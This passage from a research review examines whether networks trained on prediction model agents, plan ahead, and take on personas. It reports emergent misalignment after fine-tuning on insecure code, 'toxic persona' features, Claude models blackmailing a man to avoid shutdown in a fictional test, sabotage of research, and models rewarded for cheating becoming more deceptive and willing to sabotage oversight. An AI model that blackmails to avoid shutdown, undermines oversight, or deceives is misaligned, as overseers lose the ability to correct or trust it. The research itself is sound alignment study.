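The most direct test of the human-modelling argument is to train a network from scratch on the behaviour of agents whose goals the researchers know but leave out of the data. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, did this in two simulated worlds.

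The simpler world is a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls, placed at random in every episode. An agent has to step on certain colours in a certain order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair counts as one subgoal. Each of the sixteen training tasks is a sequence of three subgoals. In the second world, a four-legged robot called the "ant" has to walk to coloured areas by setting the torque in its eight joints. The data came from expert agents, which followed shortest paths in the grid and were trained by reinforcement learning in the ant world. The recordings contained what each agent saw and did, but not its rewards or subgoal. The networks learned to predict the next action and the next observation, and the researchers varied the weight given to predicting observations.

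A good predictor has to estimate where the agent is going, as with the walker in mazes that keep changing, and the grid network did so. Linear probes predicted the agent's current subgoal with about 30 percent accuracy in the lower layers and about 50 percent from the middle of the network upwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four equally common subgoals. Some errors are unavoidable because the probe had to predict the subgoal at every step, and an agent heading for red may begin with the same moves as one heading for green. The probe's confidence in the correct subgoal grew as the agent moved.

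To find out whether a subgoal inside the network could control its output, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and added a small linear change to its activations e at one layer:

e ← e + U e.

The researchers trained a separate matrix U for each subgoal, using further recordings labelled with the subgoals. Then they had the agent follow the network's predicted actions in a task with six subgoals instead of three. None of the transitions between subgoals in this task had occurred in training. When they switched on the right matrices in the right order, the agent completed the task with a high success rate. Applying the matrices worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could also decode the subgoal well from later layers. The later layers apparently turn a subgoal into individual moves.

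The researchers used the labels to train the matrices, to choose which matrix to apply and to decide when to switch, so the network pursued goals that people had selected. It is harder to credit the matrices with the skill of reaching those goals. Each matrix in the grid world has rank 16 and acts on 256 numbers, so about 8,000 values define it, and it is the same for every layout. A fixed linear map can't find a way round walls that change with the layout, so the frozen network must supply the route. The matrices also worked better when the underlying network had trained for longer.

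Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to change the first one's activations, using unlabelled recordings that it could read from beginning to end. It learned to switch settings almost exactly when the recorded agents changed subgoals, but its settings had weaker effects than those of the labelled version. Forcing a "go to blue" setting partway through an episode raised the ant's success from 23 to 36 percent. Forcing a transition absent from training raised success from 10 to 24 percent. The comparison with the labelled version isn't fair, because the researchers took the metacontroller's settings from noisy samples in other layouts.

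On its own, the predictor completed the long task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to make progress. Reinforcement learning succeeded when it chose among the metacontroller's settings instead of single moves. As Wang and colleagues found with mathematics problems, training on prediction had supplied the routines, and reinforcement learning determined when to use them. Training on prediction alone had given the network a representation of another agent's goal and the means of acting on it. The experiments don't establish how the network finds a route. Researchers have found look-ahead inside networks that play chess and Sokoban, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not test whether their network computes later moves before earlier ones.

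### Random moves and human moves

Kenneth Li and co-workers had earlier used similar methods to study Othello-GPT, a network they trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Arghal and colleagues recount that the network developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. In 2023, Neel Nanda and co-workers showed that a linear probe could read this representation. In the best-known version of the experiment, the games consisted of random legal moves. Nobody in the data was trying to win, so tracking goals would not have helped the network predict moves, as with the aimless walker. The board still mattered because it determines which moves are legal. A network can thus build a detailed model of a world from a list of moves alone, without modelling an agent.

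Adam Karvonen (2024) trained a network on written records of human chess games, one character at a time. This network also represented the board, along with the players' skill. Adding a "skill" direction to its activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. An estimate of skill improves predictions because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position, so it counts as an agent model, though not as an estimate of a goal. Almost everyone in the data wants to win, so the goal hardly varies and the network doesn't need to infer it from the moves.

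The network was trained without reinforcement learning, so it learned to estimate skill through prediction. The contrast with Othello-GPT is suggestive, but it is not a controlled comparison because the games differ as well as the players. Training identical networks on random and human games of chess would isolate the effect of having agents in the data.

### Predicting an agent that is still learning

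An expert's recorded behaviour shows a goal and a way of reaching it, and a record of a beginner becoming an expert also shows how to learn. In 2022 Michael Laskin and co-workers recorded the whole training histories of reinforcement learning agents, including their rewards, and trained a transformer to predict each next action from the history so far. They called the method algorithm distillation. They then tested the transformer on new tasks of the same kind, feeding its own actions and rewards back to it as input without changing its weights. Its results improved from one episode to the next, and it needed less experience than the original algorithm.

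This network comes closer than those in the other experiments to being a predictor with a goal of its own, because its actions earn more and more reward on tasks it was not trained on. As in Krueger's argument about imitation, its output is already an action. But it is also continuing the record of an agent that gets better at earning reward, as it learned to do, and the reward its actions increase is the one in its input. These results are about behaviour, so they don't show whether the network compares actions by their expected reward or follows a simpler rule, such as returning to places where a reward appeared.

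The network was trained only to predict, but reinforcement learning had produced every history in its training data. Algorithm distillation shows that prediction can pass goal-seeking behaviour from one system to another. It is weaker evidence about training on ordinary text, which rarely records someone's every action and reward from first attempt to mastery.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

People write for many reasons, and researchers who study language models usually have no record of those reasons to compare with what a model represents. Rhymed verse partly avoids this problem because the poet has to produce a certain sound at a known place. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and co-workers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving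 rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they injected a feature for "green", the model ended the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme.

Showing that a model represents a plan requires this kind of intervention, but the evidence comes from a few examples in a model whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

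Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into two criteria that researchers can apply to any text:

- *Future-token encoding:* a feature that is active now promotes a particular word that the model will write later.
- *Precursor influence:* subtracting the feature now changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the output.

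If a feature meets the first criterion but affects the output only at the step just before the word appears, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, where cues about sound and theme combined.

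They then studied the instruction-tuned version of the model, which had been further trained to follow requests, on 60 short Python exercises it could solve. Their procedure classified 24 of these, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by their second entries. While the model was writing a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would later pick out the second entry. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

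The result, 13 out of 60, is a poor estimate of how often the model plans. Nainani and colleagues did not judge whether the model had planned when the later word also appeared in the prompt, or when suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense, so the model may have planned in some of those cases. Some of the 13 could also be mistakes, because some features met both criteria even though only one of the ten words they promoted most was related to the task.

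### A plan or a constraint to look up

Maar and colleagues looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations at the end of many lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the change and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning is universal and appears in models with as few as 1 billion weights.

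Much of this evidence has a simpler explanation. In most of the models, the change worked only when applied at the last word of the first line. It may therefore have altered the model's record of the word it had to rhyme with, as though the line had ended in "night". A model that refers back to this word when producing a rhyme is following a constraint, and need not have chosen an ending in advance.

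Evidence from the line break helps separate these readings. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on activations at the line break to predict the rhyming word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens later. The probes did well on the largest models tested from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of its lines (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 78). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded and continued to rely on the last word of the first line. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

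In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that copy information from one token's position to another. At around layer 30, these heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only what they carried had about 90 percent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found a similar gap between the information a probe can read and the information a model uses. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when they replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to another animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 percent of the time. They also point out that most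 of the sentences would have suited almost any animal, so planning would have helped little.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning a word only if it represents the word in advance and that representation also shapes the words leading up to it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that doesn't show planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called. "Someone who handles financial records is" makes a better test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the coming word "accountant". Qwen-3 with 14 billion weights correctly chose "an" in more than 80 percent of such cases, while the two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in models that had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" much more likely. Suppressing random features occasionally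 made the models' choices worse, but amplifying random features didn't improve them.

The same models planned little when they wrote couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while they normally rhyme about 60 percent of the time. But their new second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones did. These models wrote most of the second line without preparing for its ending. Features that detect when a line is about to end then caused them to retrieve the rhyme from earlier in the text.

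This seems to conflict with another of Maar and colleagues' results. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had each of 23 models fill in the missing word. All 23 restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have contained some information about it. The two findings are compatible if the models prepare for the rhyme in the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night", though only in a small minority of couplets. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme also have most of their effect near the end of the line, where they can change "every trick" to "sun and rain".

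These plans span a few words in most models and perhaps a whole line in a few. Maar and colleagues found that planning generally increased with model size, as did Hanna and Ameisen, so the strongest current models may well plan further ahead than the open models in these studies.

### Did prediction produce the plans?

Claude 3.5 Haiku had a great deal of further training after it learned to predict text, and that training could in principle have contributed to its planning of the rhyme "rabbit". Most of the open models are also available as base models, before instruction tuning, so the two versions can be compared. Maar and colleagues could change the rhymes of base models too, although the instruction-tuned versions rhymed better and scored higher on most measures of planning.

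Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the Python exercises on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. If the six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 exercises, the chance of all six being in the planning group would have been about 1 in 80. However, the planning exercises may simply be harder, and the comparison included only exercises that the tuned version was known to solve.

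Nainani and colleagues often found planning in the base model too, but sometimes for the wrong word. One exercise required the formula for the tetrahedral numbers, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The base model had features promoting the "2" in that formula and others promoting a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the right one. They conclude that tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. The evidence from base models supports this for short plans.

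Training a network to predict text may nevertheless give it only a weak incentive to plan. Hanna and Ameisen mention a suggestion by Bachmann and Nagarajan that this is because the training text corrects the network's mistakes. If planning for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss on "an" falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits. Failing to plan adds no further loss, because the text supplies the correct "an" before the network has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own output, a network that writes "a" has to continue from its mistake and may lose the reward for the entire answer. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect reinforcement learning to put more pressure on networks to plan, though they did not test this.

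The rhyming experiments cannot distinguish a prediction of the poet's plan from a plan of the model's own, and there may be no difference. In a base model, the "rabbit" features represent the word with which the poet will probably end the line. If a user asks for a poem, the same features help determine what the model writes, and the plan serves the request. A goal of the model's own would have to persist across different poems, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the plan to use "rabbit" does.

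### What characters believe

Characters in stories have beliefs that differ from each other's and from the facts, and predicting what they do next depends on keeping those beliefs separate. Andreas gives an example from a version of GPT-3 in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt added that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and explained why this was wrong. In another example, Syd eats a colleague's lunch, and the model has him replace the food so that she won't notice. This continuation combines Syd's goal with a belief he wants his colleague to hold.

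Such text doesn't show how the model keeps track of the beliefs. In 2024 Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang examined the activations of language models reading short stories. Using linear probes, they could decode whether a belief was true from a character's point of view and from that of an observer who knew all the facts. Changing these activations strongly affected the models' answers to questions about what characters believed.

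Like the author types in Andreas's encyclopedia, these represent other agents' beliefs, not a goal or the model's own view. Learning them can improve a network's predictions, but the GPT-3 version Andreas used had also been trained to follow instructions, so his examples can't show that training on prediction was enough to produce them.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues gave a trained language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a goal to pursue. The model had been trained first by prediction and then by reinforcement learning. It received a grid as text and had to move to a marked square one step at a time, reasoning in words before each move. It chose fewer optimal moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was evidently following the goal's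 position rather than a habit of moving in a certain direction.

Arghal and colleagues' probes recovered a blurred map of the grid. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal according to the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58 percent would have been right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that many errors therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The 58 percent figure is hard to judge without a chance level, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so a random move would often be right on the decoded map too.

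They also trained a decoder to read the next ten moves all at once from activations. The decoder got the first move right 66 percent of the time using activations from after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 42 percent using those from before. For longer sequences the activations from before the reasoning worked better, and the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 percent of cases. Arghal and colleagues compare this with random guessing among four directions, which would succeed 0.1 percent of the time. A stricter baseline is a decoder that knows only which two directions lead towards the goal and guesses between them, which would get five moves right about 3 percent of the time on an open grid. Some of what looks like a stored plan may therefore be knowledge of where the goal is.

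It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. When Arghal and colleagues changed one layer's activations at the tokens where the probes read the map, the model's moves did not change. Its behaviour changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers together, either at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is similar to showing the model another grid. The evidence that a particular internal plan causes the moves is therefore weaker here than for the rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

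Other mazes contained a key. In one, the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. In another, Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless. In a third, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Key, but no door | 98.9 | 97.2 | 17.0 |
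| Two equal routes, key on one | 71.4 | 76.0 | 67.3 |
| Two equal routes, no key | 75.5 | 74.3 | – |

*Percentages, from Arghal and colleagues.*

Even with no door to open, the model took the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When it had two routes, it took the one with the key about two times in three. If the key had no effect, the model would be expected to take each route about half the time, although it might also have favoured that side of the maze for other reasons. Arghal and colleagues did not report how often it took the same route when the key was absent.

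The attraction to keys is the nearest thing in this study to a goal of the model's own, since nobody asked for the key and the task didn't require it, but it is weak evidence for one. The prompt explained what the key symbol meant, which may have suggested that the key mattered, and the model usually ignored the key when there was no door. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, because picking up a key nearly always leads to progress in games. The model could have learned this from predicting text about games or from later reinforcement learning. The study tested only the finished model, so its results don't show which. Testing a version saved before reinforcement learning in the same mazes would help to separate the two.

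The model clearly pursues the goal square, but the prompt assigned that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard tested, in a very simple setting, whether a network's own goals can be found by inspecting its weights, which would avoid having to think of the right maze. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers could do it. They argue that goals have no unique signature in a network, because many different sets of weights can realise the same goal. Their result suggests that researchers who find a way to read goals in one network may have to start afresh with the next. It doesn't count against Kobayashi and colleagues' probes, which read the activations of a single network as it followed a particular agent.

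## Do the agents a network has learned to model shape how it behaves?

Developers build a chatbot by taking a network that has learned to predict many different people and training it further to produce the words of one speaker, the assistant. The assistant's habits may come partly from the people and characters the network already modelled, although a network that can predict a villain's next words doesn't have to behave like a villain.

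In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this idea, which they credit to Andreas and several others. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, the model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems in films and news reports. Post-training, the later stages, selects one of these characters and refines it into the Assistant. On this account, each training example, which pairs an input with a reply, makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that input, even in ways the example doesn't mention.

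The strictest version treats post-training as Bayesian updating. Suppose a model initially assigns odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is an honest programmer rather than a malicious one. The malicious programmer puts a security hole in half of all programs, and the honest one leaves a hole by accident in 1 percent. Training on a program with an unrequested hole then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so two such programs raise them to about 25 to 1 in favour. The model would now predict malice even in replies unrelated to code. If the user had asked for the hole, both programmers would have supplied it, and the odds would not have changed. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it makes clear predictions.

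They also give an example of a character appearing in a model's output. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. The opening words forced the model to name a secret goal, so the example is evidence about where its idea of a scheming AI comes from, but hardly any evidence that it has this goal.

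### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-workers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions, which Betley and co-workers called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching.

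The teaching control matters most for the persona account. Learning to write code with security holes was evidently not enough to make a model malicious, and the context of the request made the difference, as in the calculation above. Developers now use this effect deliberately in "inoculation prompting", where they change the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, so that the behaviour counts as following instructions.

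Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They gave fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o a set of 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects produced more misalignment than training on insecure code, and training on good advice produced none. They also cite work by Turner and co-workers in which even fairly small models, with 14 billion weights, gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time while remaining 99 percent coherent.

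The loss of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning on bad advice makes a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, that model scored 7 percent for misalignment, mostly because of a few narrow problems.

The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for bad answers. It too became misaligned, even though it had no bad answers to copy. They suggest that general malice is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. The effect was also easy to reverse, which supports this explanation. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1 percent, and training it on a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent.

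However, real training is less sensitive than the Bayesian calculation. In mixed datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 75 percent of the code was insecure, or when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong. Under the Bayesian calculation, with the invented figures for the two programmers, less than 25 percent insecure programs would have been enough.

### Looking for the character inside

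Wang and colleagues then looked for a change of character in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from the model's pretraining data, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. To test whether these features caused misalignment, they added each one's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models' activations made those models less misaligned.

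In pretraining text, the most effective feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. It is also strongly active on prompts that try to get around safety training by assigning the model a role. Adding the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

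These interventions show that the features can produce and suppress misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning works only through them. Wang and colleagues chose the ten features because they had large effects, and adjusted the strength of each intervention, allowing up to 10 percent of answers to be incoherent. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any one model's pattern of misbehavior.

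Other findings are correlations. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. The rise was already visible when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the models still scored 0 percent for misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning. The reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. This would be expected if they had switched character, but such remarks may not describe what caused the answers.

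In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models brought their rates of misaligned answers nearly back to the original levels. Fine-tuning had also weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. The team searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that controlled misalignment and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. The steering shows that the features affect behavior, but the search doesn't show that the stories created the features. Testing that would require training a model without the stories.

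Anthropic's work on persona vectors, by Chen and co-workers (2025), starts with a named trait such as "evil" or "sycophancy" instead of searching millions of features. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automatic procedure turns a description of the trait into two contrasting groups of responses, and the persona vector is the difference between their average activations:

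v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it).

Researchers can then replace h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. They can also monitor the model, without changing it, by measuring how far its activations point along v. Marks and colleagues report that adding the vectors caused the corresponding behaviour, and that the vectors also tracked changes of character, whether these came from fine-tuning, instructions or examples in the prompt. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning and prompting select characters in much the same way, though different causes could also produce the same behaviour through a shared direction without otherwise working alike.

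It is debatable whether any of these features is an agent model. Wang and colleagues note that many of them encode a property of a long stretch of text, and sarcasm can belong to a genre as well as to a speaker. The toxic persona feature is a stronger candidate because it responds to a type of character and to instructions to play one. It resembles the author types in Andreas's encyclopedia more than the subgoals Kobayashi and colleagues decoded. None of the ten features represents a particular outcome that a character is trying to bring about.

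### Changing the AIs in the training data

If the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, changing those characters should change the Assistant. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and co-workers showed that descriptions alone can affect behaviour. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

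*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by varying only the material about AI in the pretraining data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text without documents that discussed AI or depicted evil non-human minds, about 9 percent of the pretraining data. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, that showed AIs in dangerous situations behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Each model was then told in a prompt that it was an AI assistant and asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

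| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| AI material removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

*Percentage of misaligned choices before post-training, from Tice and colleagues.*

The stories of good AIs had a large effect, even on questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents. The evidence that stories of bad AIs do harm is weaker. Every question had two options, presented in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned one 50 percent of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad AIs also chose it about half the time, which shows no clear preference for misbehaving, and it did no worse than the ordinary model on the held-out questions. The best evidence that existing discussion of AI does harm is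 that removing it from the training data improved the model's behavior.

The benefit of the stories of good AIs lasted through post-training. With an added prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on stories of bad AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, which complicates the idea that a model behaves like the AIs it has read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

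OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported less encouraging results from a larger-scale test. Researchers trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, which depicted either good or bad AIs. They then trained these copies and an unmodified one to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, their average scores did not differ significantly. In conversation, both altered models did at least as well as the unmodified one on every test, and the model trained on bad AIs did best on one. Reading about AI safety at all may have helped more than whether the AIs in the documents were good or bad. The documents came to 340 million tokens,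 compared with more than 5 billion in the original study, so more documents might have worked better.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why Claude 4 models often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, the model has an assigned goal, learns from emails that it is about to be shut down, and can prevent this by blackmailing a man over an affair. Kutasov and colleagues argue that safety training consisting mainly of conversations had left a gap, and that the model treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

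Kutasov and colleagues then trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

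Reasons also mattered when the model was trained on examples of its own conduct. Examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in similar tests lowered the average rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. This fits the persona account, since a refusal with reasons reveals more about a character than a refusal alone.

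The improvements from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's experiment was a harder test of retention because it rewarded mathematics and code. The two experiments also used different documents, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, trace blackmail by Google's Gemini largely to the "teacher", an earlier model that wrote the example answers for fine-tuning. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with another model's removed the behaviour, but leaving out those prompts altogether did not. The immediate source was therefore the teacher's text rather than science fiction. The teacher may have acquired the tendency from stories in its own pretraining, but they didn't test that.

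Anthropic's own researchers have reported limits to these methods. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

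### Goals that no character had

All these models learned from human text. Even Tice and colleagues' filtered model, which saw fewer fictional robots, read hundreds of billions of tokens by and about people, including ambitious and deceitful ones. The experiments suggest that the agent models a network has learned can influence how it behaves. They can't show how a network without any agent models would behave after the same later training. That network would have no model of a villain to act like, but reinforcement learning might give it goals in another way.

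Marks and colleagues expect post-training to mostly reuse characters the model has already learned, because that is a simple way to fit examples of a helpful assistant in conversation. They expect this reason to weaken as developers do more post-training, and they cite mixed evidence on how much a model can learn at that stage. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve hard chess puzzles.

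They also describe how a goal could arise without belonging to any character. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention. Each character could be sincere and have no interest in engagement, even though the switching increased it. Studying the characters one at a time would not reveal this goal.

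One of their experiments found that the model's preferences also showed up in text it wrote as the user. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than answer, a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the side of the coin that led to its preferred task, while the base model usually gave each side about 50 percent.

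Post-training therefore introduced the bias. The bias affected text that was supposed to come from someone else, which is what we would expect if the goal belonged to the network itself. A simpler explanation is that safety training discourages harmful material wherever it appears. Marks and colleagues found that post-trained models also refuse to continue instructions for making anthrax when no user or assistant is involved. Repeating the coin experiment with two harmless tasks, a dull one and one the model prefers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

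Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This would be useful in a case from Wang and colleagues, who trained models to cheat on real programming tasks. The models still scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing character, taught a new habit, or done some of both.

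Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has not first learned to model a range of characters. In 2017 David Silver and co-workers trained randomly initialised networks to superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without showing them any human games.

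## Can a network learn to plan from data that contain no agents?

Leaving people out of the training data closes one route to planning, the one described in the human-modelling argument. But some tasks reward search whatever the data are about, as Yudkowsky's example of the factored numbers suggests. Silver and co-workers' networks became superhuman players without predicting any human moves.

### When learned search pays for itself

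Hubinger and colleagues describe this second route with a simple model that measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining options, so choosing one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can apply P bits in total, and it has to prepare the network for N task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can use all its bits on rules tailored to single instances, or it can use f(x) of them to build a search routine, which the network then runs to narrow the options by x bits in each instance.

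Training spreads the remaining P − f(x) bits over N instances, but the search routine works at full strength on every one. The total for each instance is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, without spending more than P.

Suppose that P = 1000 and f(x) = 50x. Training can then include at most 20 bits of search, and the total becomes 1000/N + (1 − 50/N)x. Each bit of search lowers the total if N is below 50 and raises it if N is above 50, so in the second case training does best to use all 20 bits.

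| Instances (N) | No search (x = 0) | Full search (x = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

*Bits of optimization per instance, for P = 1000 and f(x) = 50x.*

The result is all or nothing only because each bit of search is equally hard to build. If each further bit is harder to build than the last, say with f(x) = 2.5x², the best choice at N = 50 is 10 bits of search and 15 bits of tailored rules.

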